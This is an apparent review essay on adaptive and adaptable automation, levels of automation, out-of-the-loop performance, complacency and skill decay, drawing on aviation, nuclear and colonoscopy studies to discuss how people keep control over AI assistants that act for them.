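# Adaptive and adaptable automation as models for keeping people engaged when AI assistants decide for them

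## Levels of automation and who sets them

Adaptive automation and adaptable automation are two designs for machines whose share of a job can change while people are using them. In an adaptive system the machine can shift work to or from the person, while in an adaptable system only the person can. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have developed both ideas since the 1970s, mostly for pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators. They wanted to keep people involved, because those who only watch a machine tend to lose track of what it is doing and, in time, lose the skill to do without it. Designers of AI assistants that run errands for individuals now face the same question of who should control the division of work.

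A self-employed translator gives an AI assistant access to her bank card, calendar and email. In January it drafts replies to clients, proposes times for the dentist and finds cheap printer ink, and she approves each step. By March she approves nearly everything without reading it. How much should the assistant handle in April, and who should decide? The company that built it may have fixed the level in advance, the software could treat her unbroken run of approvals as a reason to stop asking, or the level could stay the same until she changes it in the settings. The assistant might handle her errands identically in April under all three arrangements, but probably not by the following winter.

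### Ten levels and four functions

A level of automation is how much of a task a machine does and how much authority it has to decide. The standard vocabulary for these levels comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. A fully autonomous robot would have suited the work, but nobody knew how to build one, so Sheridan and Verplank sorted the ways a person and a machine can share control into ten levels.

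At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer lays out all the options, at level 3 it offers a short list, and at level 4 it suggests one course of action, which the person can take or leave. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it announces what it is about to do and gives the person a limited time to veto. At levels 7 to 9 it acts without asking and reports afterwards, either always (7), only on request (8) or only if its own rules call for a report (9). At level 10 it decides and acts, ignoring the person.

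The translator's assistant began at level 5 for printer ink, where it found a seller and ordered after she said yes. At level 6 it would order unless she objected by the evening, and at level 7 it would order and then send her the receipt. She has stopped reading the messages, so at level 6 the assistant would place orders that her silence would have prevented at level 5.

A single level of automation is too coarse a description for most jobs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. An assistant that orders a user's ink, for example, reads her past orders (acquiring), works out that the cartridge will run dry next week (analysing), picks a seller (choosing) and pays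 (acting). If she is careful, she might leave the first two functions entirely to the assistant but insist on approving the seller and the payment. With her correspondence she may prefer a different split, deciding herself whether to accept a job and leaving the assistant to write and send the letter.

So the assistant has no single level of automation. Purchases, appointments and correspondence each involve four functions, which makes twelve settings, and a user who says "it does more for me than it used to" could mean a change in any of them. Christopher Miller's dimensions of delegation add more ways to vary the arrangement. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, use "degree of automation" for a combined measure that rises when the machine gains authority or when its authority extends to later functions, so letting the assistant pay is a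 larger step than letting it read.

### Who may change the level

The level of automation doesn't determine who may change it. The right to change the level is called invocation authority. For example, two translators might both have assistants that order ink at level 6. The first chose that level from a menu, while the second's assistant moved itself there after she gave twenty approvals in a row. Both get the same message tonight and the same few hours to object. If neither changes her habits, the first will still be at level 6 next year, but the second may have drifted to level 8 without ever making a choice. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, a review for NASA, places adaptive automation anywhere from level 3 to level 9, so one can infer very little from the level about who controls it.

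Automation is static when the designer fixes its level in advance. In *Adaptive Automation*, a study for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) say that designers typically choose the level that suits a system and leave it unchanged. Some proposals for governing AI would also fix the level in advance. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose setting a system's authority according to risk, with full authority for basic customer support, supervised proposals for shopping suggestions, and a purely supporting role in surgery.

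Automation is adaptive when the system itself can change the level during use. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) gives the example of the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes the controls of a fighter aircraft when it detects that the plane is about to hit the ground. The event or measurement that sets off such a change, in this case the imminent crash, is called the trigger. Automation is adaptable when only the human operator changes the level, as a driver does by switching cruise control on and off.

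Researchers define "adaptive" and "adaptable" differently, which affects how their experiments should be read. The National Academies follow Reinhard Oppermann, who in 1994 separated systems that adapt themselves from systems that the user adapts. The psychologist Mark Scerbo uses a different distinction. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues explain that only the user initiates changes in an adaptable system, whereas both the user and the system can do so in a truly adaptive one. An assistant that raises its own level but lets the translator lower it again is therefore adaptive in Scerbo's sense. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) define adaptive systems as changing their behaviour "often without explicit instructions from their users", which allows for some changes that users request. O'Hara and Higgins use the broadest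 definition, counting the operator's command as one of the possible triggers. Their conclusion that adaptive automation generally improved task performance therefore covers some systems in which the operator initiated the changes, and which Oppermann would have called adaptable.

Adaptive and adaptable automation are the ends of a range. Oppermann, Rashev and Kinshuk mark five points along it in *Adaptability and Adaptivity in Learning Systems*. At the first, the system changes itself and the user has no control. At the second, it changes itself but tells the user beforehand. At the third, it suggests changes and the user picks. At the fourth, the user asks for a change and the system carries it out, and at the fifth, the user does it all. This is close to Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, applied to choosing the level of automation rather than to buying ink. An assistant could sit at level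 8 for purchases, buying without telling the translator, and at level 4 for its own authority, where it could suggest that the translator let it stop asking but could not make that change itself.

The history helps explain why researchers disagreed about who should hold this authority. In the 1950s, they compared lists of what people do better and what machines do better, and divided the work permanently. Hancock and colleagues trace the idea of a changing division to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960, and credit William Rouse, who had been writing about it since 1976, with its first systematic treatment for human behaviour. In a later statement, which Prinzel reproduces, Rouse argued that help should increase when the task is about to overwhelm the person, and that the machine will probably have to initiate the increase because the person will by then be too busy. In 1996,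 Scerbo set out the possible triggers for changing the division, from critical events to physiological measurements.

Oppermann was thinking of office software, where no one is in immediate danger. Oppermann and colleagues report that many authors wanted the user of such software in control, partly because a program that adapts to people has to monitor them. For teaching software they recommended the reverse, because students often misjudge how much they have understood. The answers thus depended on whether the person is free to operate the switch and whether she can tell what she needs. The translator has plenty of time to open a settings menu, so Rouse's argument hardly applies to her, but she may be no better than a student at noticing what she no longer knows.

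### The dispute over levels

Some researchers think the ladder misdescribes joint work. Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected in 2002 that dividing functions this way treats people and machines as interchangeable parts, as if a machine could take over one task and leave the rest of the job unchanged. In practice, the rest of the job changes too. When an AI assistant writes to a translator's clients for her, she saves an hour of typing but takes on the new task of checking the letters, and she no longer learns in passing that a client is about to change publishers.

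Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues developed the objection in detail in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). Among other things, they doubt that the levels form an order. A machine that only offers options ranks below one that chooses among them. But if it filters the options, and the person has no other way to learn what it left out, it is hard to say which of the two holds the power. This is a problem for the translator, who may think of a shortlist of three sellers as the cautious setting. It also counts against treating the early functions, reading and sorting, as harmless.

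They also object that later authors applied the scheme to whole jobs, when the original table described levels for "a single elemental decisive step". Almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. For example, a car that cannot cope with traffic may still be fully autonomous at following an empty road. Even for a single task, whether a machine counts as autonomous depends on what the word means. A machine that can do all the work unaided but acts only on command is self-sufficient but does not direct itself. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. Johnson and colleagues want designers to start with what the person and the machine need from each other at each step, such as the reasons for a suggestion, the machine's confidence in it, or the person's preferences.

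David Kaber and Mica Endsley, whose experiments supply much of the evidence on levels, answered the critics in 2018. The National Academies summarise their reply in four points. Levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning. They let researchers test systematically how automation affects people's awareness, workload and performance. They can change during use, so they do not presuppose a fixed division of labour. And designers have to make these choices anyway, whatever they call them. The third point seems sound, since adaptive and adaptable systems do change levels during use. But it does not really answer the complaint about interchangeable parts, because designers can let tasks move back and forth and still wrongly assume that the rest of the job stays the same.

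The claim about systematic testing is the weakest of the four. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, himself asks for better descriptions of how people respond to the various levels, as a basis for detailed design frameworks. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that more detail would help. Of the 18 experiments in a leading meta-analysis, they found only four with participants other than students. With more automation, routine performance improved in one of the four, got worse in another, and showed no clear trend in the other two. In their own study of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator, routine performance and workload showed no trend, and the operators' situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening and what would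 come next) rose with the level of automation, although the usual model predicts a fall. These results make it risky to apply findings from students in a laboratory to experienced people at work, though five studies with such different tasks cannot show that levels never matter.

The ladder has also worked poorly in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation working group's finding that several airlines had written explicit levels into their policies and then dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight-management computer on and off independently, and the combinations do not fall in order from low to high. The revised policies keep a rule about invocation authority, which lets the pilot use whichever combination suits the situation.

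The critics are probably right that levels of automation predict little about how skilled people will perform. But the scheme still works as a description of what a machine may do without a person's approval, one decision at a time, and Sheridan and Verplank intended little more. Who may rearrange the work does not depend on the scheme.

### Why it matters for a faithful assistant

Much AI safety research examines whether a system does what the person it acts for wants. The translator's assistant could pass that test every day and still end up running most of her affairs. She asks it to take over the invoices, then the client letters, then the choice of which jobs to accept, and it does as she asks. Many of these handovers might count as low-risk on a scale like Liu and Xu's, which grades tasks one at a time, and nobody ever decides how much she should hand over in total. Kulveit and colleagues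 (2025) make a related argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people as workers, consumers, soldiers and voters. As AI takes over those roles, institutions depend less on people, and people become less able to steer them. A strike or a boycott has little force against institutions that no longer need the strikers' labour or the boycotters' money. Losing influence in one sphere also makes it harder to keep in others, since economic power can buy political influence, and the result might be irreversible even if no AI ever seized power. This is a theoretical argument about institutions, and experiments with pilots cannot confirm it. The experiments are relevant to the smaller case of the translator, who can in principle take everything back, provided she has kept track of what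 the assistant has been doing and can do the work herself.

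## How people lose track when a machine does the work

To take a task back from a machine, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand the situation and act in time. People who have only been watching the machine tend to do this more slowly and less accurately than people who have been doing the task themselves. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, where the loop is the cycle of looking, deciding, acting and seeing what happens.

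*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific in the 1980s. One of its engines was gradually failing, but the autopilot compensated, so the crew noticed nothing until the autopilot could no longer do so. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

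### From watching to slow recovery

People also find things out by acting, so they begin to miss information as soon as they stop. A pilot who is steering can feel a weak engine pull the aircraft to one side. A translator who writes to her own clients knows what she promised them, because she had to decide what to promise.

People also start to look elsewhere. In *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, Willems and Heiney (2002) tracked the eyes of 16 certified air traffic controllers in a simulator. With more automation, controllers in the assisting role looked less at the radar and more at the new software, which predicted conflicts between aircraft. The evidence from cars is less clear. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that only some earlier studies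 found a marked increase in glances away from the road.

People's understanding suffers next. They may still see each event but be less likely to know why it happened or what will follow, partly because they remember what they have worked out themselves better than what they have read. They are then slow to notice a failure. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites an experiment in which air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at spotting conflicts. Even after operators notice a problem, they may need considerable time to understand the situation before they can act, and by then it may be too late, as Willems and Heiney point out in their review of earlier research. People can fall out of the loop in minutes with their skills intact, though over months or years they may lose the skills as well.

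### Complacency

Complacency, which means not checking usually reliable automation enough, is a separate problem that often contributes to the same accidents. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) cites the passenger ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its crew trusted the automatic navigation for about 24 hours. The accident cost more than $7 million.

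People can be complacent about a machine while doing most of the work themselves. In 1987 the crew of a Northwest Airlines jet took off from Detroit with the flaps and slats wrongly set. They were relying on an automatic warning and did not check the settings themselves. The warning failed, and the crash killed all but one of the people on board. Kaber and Endsley count this as an out-of-the-loop accident, even though the pilots were actively flying the plane.

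People can also lose track because the machine gives them poor feedback. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed while approaching Strasbourg. According to SA Technologies, Endsley's consultancy, one possible cause is that the crew entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to enter an angle of 3.3 degrees. The unit appeared only on the selection button, so a glance at the display would not have shown which one they had entered.

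A translator who skims the letters her AI assistant has drafted, because the last thirty were fine, is complacent. Another translator may read every letter closely and still be out of the loop. Because the assistant also handled the earlier correspondence, she can't see that today's letter offers a discount the client never asked for, and a reminder to check more carefully would do little for her. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley treats complacency as one of several causes of lost awareness, along with poor displays, lapses of attention and a loss of mental engagement.

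### Stopping the simulation to ask

Researchers usually measure situation awareness by interrupting people. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, a simulation freezes at random moments and the screens go blank. Participants quickly answer questions about what was happening, and the researchers score the answers against the simulator's data. Some questions test what participants perceived, others what they understood, and others what they expected to happen next. The translator might be asked whom the assistant wrote to this morning, whether the museum catalogue is behind schedule, and whether two deadlines will conflict next week.

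People are bad at judging their own awareness, so asking them about it is not a reliable way to measure it. Endsley reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own awareness corresponded very poorly to objective measures. She also cites a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% of whom believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, although 45% reported more complacency and 15% reported mind-wandering and driving while tired. Endsley suggests that awareness may become more variable with Autopilot, as drivers have more time to look around but don't notice when they have stopped paying attention.

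The freeze technique also has limits, because it tests what people can recall with the screens blank. Someone who has forgotten an aircraft's altitude may still know where to look it up. The choice of measure can also affect the result. Willems and Heiney combined freezes with timed questions, self-ratings and the judgement of expert observers. They conclude that more automation lowered the controllers' awareness, but they also report that awareness was lower with partial automation than with no automation or full automation. Where the observers saw a difference in how well the controllers worked, they rated the work better with more automation.

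### Two experiments with students

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris gave students a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, made some or all of the decisions. When the system failed, students with low awareness of the situation took longer to decide. Those who had kept part of the decision-making stayed more aware and were better able to continue by hand. Endsley and Kiris thought the students most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively working things out to passively taking in information. The study links low awareness to slow decisions but does not prove that one caused the other.

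In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber looked more closely at which parts of a task matter. They divided the work into monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They defined ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both. These levels differ from Sheridan and Verplank's.

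The experiment tested 30 students and is evidently the same one that Kaber and Endsley had already described in 1997. The students watched coloured boxes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for any that reached the centre, and there were always too many to catch. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times, leaving the student to work by hand for a minute. In each of the other two, the task was frozen three times while the student answered questions.

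Automating the implementation helped most while everything worked. Students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the targets and the computer helped to eliminate them. "Batch processing", in which students lined up targets in advance for the computer, was among the best arrangements in normal running. But it was among the worst when the automation failed, because students recovered more slowly and dealt with fewer boxes by hand. Students who picked targets one at a time, with the computer's help, got a similar benefit without the same drop in performance after a failure. The equivalent for the translator might be approving each payment as it comes up, instead of approving the whole month's payments on the first.

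Kaber and Endsley suggest that the students recovered slowly because they were concentrating on targets further down the queue and overlooked what was happening at the time. Complacency is not a very convincing explanation, since the automation failed three times in ten minutes and the students had little reason to trust it.

The awareness results fit the usual account less well. The levels differed only on the questions about understanding. Students understood the situation better when the computer selected the targets or helped select them, even under full automation. Kaber and Endsley think students who had to select targets had less time to take in the rest of the screen. At one level, which combined computer selection with advance queuing, understanding was relatively good but recovery was relatively poor. So people need more than awareness, at least as the freezes measured it, to take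 over successfully.

### The lumberjack effect

The 2014 meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning criticise covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Its main result was that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this result in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, and call it the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall further.

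The original experiments rarely reported how large their effects were. The meta-analysis therefore ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and ranked their outcomes, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. It then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the outcome always rose with automation and −1 means it always fell.

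| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Main task, after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Second task, while the automation worked | 8 | 0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in normal operation is the most reliable of these findings. The workload result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and one of its inputs looks doubtful. The meta-analysis reports that workload rose with automation in Endsley and Kaber's experiment, but their own summary reports lower workload when the computer did the selecting. Awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two, including Endsley and Kaber's. The measure of awareness was also very broad. For example, it counted following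 a machine's wrong advice as a loss of awareness, although participants might just not have checked the advice.

The best-known finding is that when automation goes from analysing information to choosing an action, performance improves in normal operation but worsens after a failure. In six experiments that compared automation on either side of this line, the correlations were 0.68 and −0.90 respectively. The suggested reason is that people have to understand a situation to choose an action themselves, but not to receive a choice. If this is right, an assistant that tells the translator which clients owe her money poses little risk, but one that decides which of them to chase poses much more.

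The figure of −0.90 is weakly supported. According to the meta-analysis's table of results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and members of the meta-analysis team had carried out both. The line between analysis and choice is plausible and agrees with Endsley and Kiris's explanation, but two experiments can't show that performance after a failure gets sharply worse at exactly that point. Endsley and Kaber's students had trouble at a different point, when they queued targets they had chosen themselves.

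A later study supports the general trade-off. In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) had people run a simplified chemical plant with different amounts of automation. More automation improved control in normal conditions but led to lower awareness and worse control after a fault. An earlier version with 101 psychology students had shown no differences in awareness. The researchers thought this might be because the students had too little training and too much to do.

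### Nuclear operators and the replies

Most of this evidence comes from students who learned an unfamiliar task within a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. In a talk two years earlier, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they had reanalysed four older nuclear studies and found little sign of the effect.

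In one of these studies, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when something failed. They had never worked with automation that ran the whole plant, so they seemed likely to fall out of the loop. The researchers looked for such moments using awareness scores, task performance, recordings, interviews and a process expert who pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track. They found 17 suspected cases and 127 in which the operators appeared to be in the loop. After experts examined the 17 suspected cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

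Two experiments from 2002 varied how much of the operating procedures a computer carried out. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient and had no significant effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. But the sample was small, and most participants were engineers working alone, whereas real control rooms have licensed operators working in crews. In the second, which used licensed operators, awareness rose with automation. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that this experiment used an unfamiliar awareness questionnaire, but point out that it had picked up differences between scenarios.

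Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulation, measures and results were too limited to support so strong a conclusion. They have a point, since the lumberjack effect is mainly a prediction about what happens when automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning's summary table includes a result for performance after a failure for the first 2002 experiment but not for the second, which is their most striking counterexample. And the absence of a significant effect in a small experiment may mean only that there were too few people to detect one.

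The critics still have a strong case against applying the student results to professionals. In the table that Jamieson and Skraaning take from the meta-analysis, only one experiment with professionals has a result for performance after a failure. That experiment, with air traffic controllers, found that the degree of automation had no effect on this or any other outcome. But the controllers in Willems and Heiney's study, also professionals, did lose awareness. So it seems wrong to say either that experts are immune or that the size of the effect in students predicts its size in experts.

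How much awareness people lose may depend on what they do with the time automation saves. Software that works through a written procedure can free an operator to watch the plant. Similarly, the students in Endsley and Kaber's study understood more when they did not have to choose. Someone who spends the time on another task would lose track of the first one. This would explain why some of the results conflict, although the meta-analysis found no clear difference between single-task and multiple-task experiments.

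The translator fits neither group well. She is an expert in translation but a novice at supervising software, and unlike a control-room operator, she has no crew and has never practised for a software failure. She also got an assistant to free up time for other things, so she is unlikely to spend that time watching it work.

### Checking an AI assistant's work

Endsley argues that the out-of-the-loop problem carries over to AI. Her "automation conundrum" is that the more automation there is, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. She wrote in 2023, when chatbots made many more obvious mistakes than they do now, but better AI does not weaken this part of her argument, because if an assistant makes one serious mistake a year, its user has very little reason to be paying attention when it happens.

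She also thinks that AI based on machine learning makes the problem worse. Users struggle to work out what such a system bases its decisions on, and if the system keeps changing, what they have learned about its weaknesses may become out of date. These are reasons to expect that people will find AI hard to oversee, but we can't estimate from them how many errors people will miss.

Checking an AI system's work sometimes means overseeing an agent, a system that carries out a series of actions, and the user may have to take over halfway through. *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance* describes a shift from AI that recommends to AI that acts on its own. If the translator has to step in while her assistant is negotiating a fee, she needs to know what it has already offered, what the client has refused and what is still open. Her position is close to that of a pilot whose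 autopilot has just disconnected, so the out-of-the-loop account applies fairly directly.

At other times the user checks a finished piece of work, as when a translator reviews a contract that a machine has translated. If she misses an error, she may not have lost track of anything. She might have grown complacent and skimmed the text because earlier ones were good, or she might not know the legal term in question. She might also have read the machine's version first and then found it hard to think of a better one. Endsley describes this last effect as anchoring, in which people start from the AI's answer and look for evidence that bears on it, so the machine's bias can reinforce their own. Doing more of the work herself would help with only some of these problems.

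Researchers therefore can't tell from an error-detection rate alone whether people have fallen out of the loop. If readers catch, say, 60% of the mistakes in an AI-written report, that resembles the slow failure detection in the automation experiments, but the cause could be entirely different. To find the cause, researchers would have to compare people who supervise an AI agent with people who do the same task themselves, interrupt both groups with questions about the current state of the work, and then have the first group take over. The methods already exist in aviation. In a 2026 experiment, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory (USAARL) had 24 army aviators work with automation that adjusted to their workload. It measured their awareness with SAGAT and recorded their performance, eye movements and heart activity. A similar test for the translator could be quite simple: switching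 off her assistant on an ordinary workday, asking her what it had been doing, and timing how long she took to finish the job.

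## How skills fade when they go unused

If an AI assistant breaks down in the middle of a fee negotiation, the translator it works for can catch up by reading the messages, but they will not help her much if she has forgotten how to negotiate. People can regain awareness of a situation within minutes. In one experiment, people monitored a task better after doing it themselves for only ten minutes. Reversing skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, may take retraining.

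### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, explains why automation makes operators likely to lose their skills and why that loss is serious. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the machine and step in when it can't do the job. By then something has usually gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling, so the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average. But the machine has taken over the routine work that used to keep operators skilled.

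The loss of skill shows when an operator moves a plant from one setting to another. An experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to the new level, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. A skilled operator who has spent a long time watching may have become a beginner again. If the output then swings, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his adjustments.

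Knowledge fades as well. People recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that operators who had once run their plants by hand were relying on skills that the next generation would never have.

She treated awareness as a separate problem, which skill alone does not solve. Even operators who ran their plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

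Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. The most successful systems may need the largest investment in training because they rarely need a human to step in. A translator whose assistant fails once in three years, for example, gets almost none of the practice in correcting it that weekly mistakes would give her. The argument rests on general findings about memory and on examples from plants, so it offers little evidence of how fast people lose their skills or which ones they lose first.

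### What airline pilots kept and lost

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps remained and picturing where the aircraft was.

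Airline pilots fly regularly, but computers do much of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether pilots' flying skills suffer as a result. They put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, in a simulator for about five hours and took away different parts of the automation. A copilot working with the researchers followed orders but gave no advice.

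The pilots could still fly by hand. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the aids switched off, yet during the arrival and approach they kept to their assigned course, speed and altitude about as well without the aids as with them. They had more trouble breaking off a landing and climbing away, but mainly when part of the automation was still running. With partial automation, they missed their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 32 with no aids.

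Navigation went much worse. Casner and colleagues switched off the flight-management computer and had the pilots find their way with radio beacons, which they had all trained on but no longer practised with. Only one pilot made no significant errors. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Fifteen of the 16 tuned in the beacon correctly, so they still remembered how to use the equipment. But they failed to keep checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what to do next, which the computer normally does for them.

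The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments and made some instruments give false readings. The pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong but often did not follow it up. When one altimeter gave false readings, five pilots never checked the other altimeters, which were working, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set it off four times or more.

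Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could show which skills were weak but had to infer that those skills had faded. For navigation, the inference seems reasonable because the pilots had all trained thoroughly and the 1971 study had found the same pattern. The inference is weaker for faulty instruments, because three of the 16 pilots said they had never had much training with them. Pilots who fly without automation every day might also fail to handle a false airspeed reading, and the study had no such group for comparison.

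Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that people may keep their skills if they closely follow what the automation is doing. But the pilots who daydreamed might have been weaker navigators to begin with, or might have daydreamed because they could no longer follow the route.

Running one's own affairs seems closer to navigating than to steering. After two years without filling in an invoice form, the translator can probably still do it. It is harder to remember which clients pay late and which deadline comes next, or to notice that an offer is unusually low. However, she has more time than a pilot and can look things up or ask a colleague. Her knowledge can also go out of date. If the going rate for legal translation has risen while the assistant was negotiating for her, she would not learn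 the new rate by practising on old cases.

### Doctors on the days without AI

The most widely discussed evidence that AI erodes expert skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting these growths in late 2021. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations unaided. All 19 doctors were experts, averaging more than 27 years' experience.

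In the three months before the software arrived, these doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. On days with AI the rate was 25.3%, no better than before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials comparing days with and without AI might exaggerate its benefit if doctors do worse than they used to on the days without it.

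The drop has other possible explanations. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. The study had no figures on how long they spent looking, which would have helped to settle this. The drop was also largest at the two centres with the highest starting rates, as one would expect if their earlier results had been partly luck.

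Two other studies found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 patients over three years at a single centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline over that period, but doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. In their *Reply to Henry and East* of February 2026, Okumura and colleagues say that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and methods to allow a firm conclusion.

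The other study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The study of Norwegian doctors measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

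| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse at the end than at the beginning. However, they had gained a year or more of experience, which might have masked some loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors are a better comparison with the Polish study. Their odds of finding a polyp after they stopped using the AI were 0.93 times their odds before they started, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding figure in the Polish study was 0.69. Although the two studies counted different things, the Norwegian result is consistent with a small lasting loss, but hardly with one as large as the Polish estimate.

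Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and any effect may disappear once the software is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had probably become complacent and were searching less carefully, but had not lost their ability. But the Norwegian doctors also did dozens or hundreds of unaided examinations in the last phase, so they could have relearned any skills they had lost.

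*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the loss of unaided skill as a possible effect that needs better studies. That seems right, and may even give the idea of skill loss too much credit, since the nine studies it appraises in detail leave out both studies that found no decline.

### Skills that people never acquire

The doctors had learned to find adenomas long before they had AI. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title for novices who instead rely on AI from the start and never become good. Bainbridge's second generation of plant operators would be an example. Unlike these novices, a rusty expert can brush up and still has some memory of what good work looks like.

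In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this on 52 mostly junior programmers. All used the programming language Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

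The programmers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill programmers would most need to check an AI system's code. The group without AI ran into more errors during the task, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors helped that group learn.

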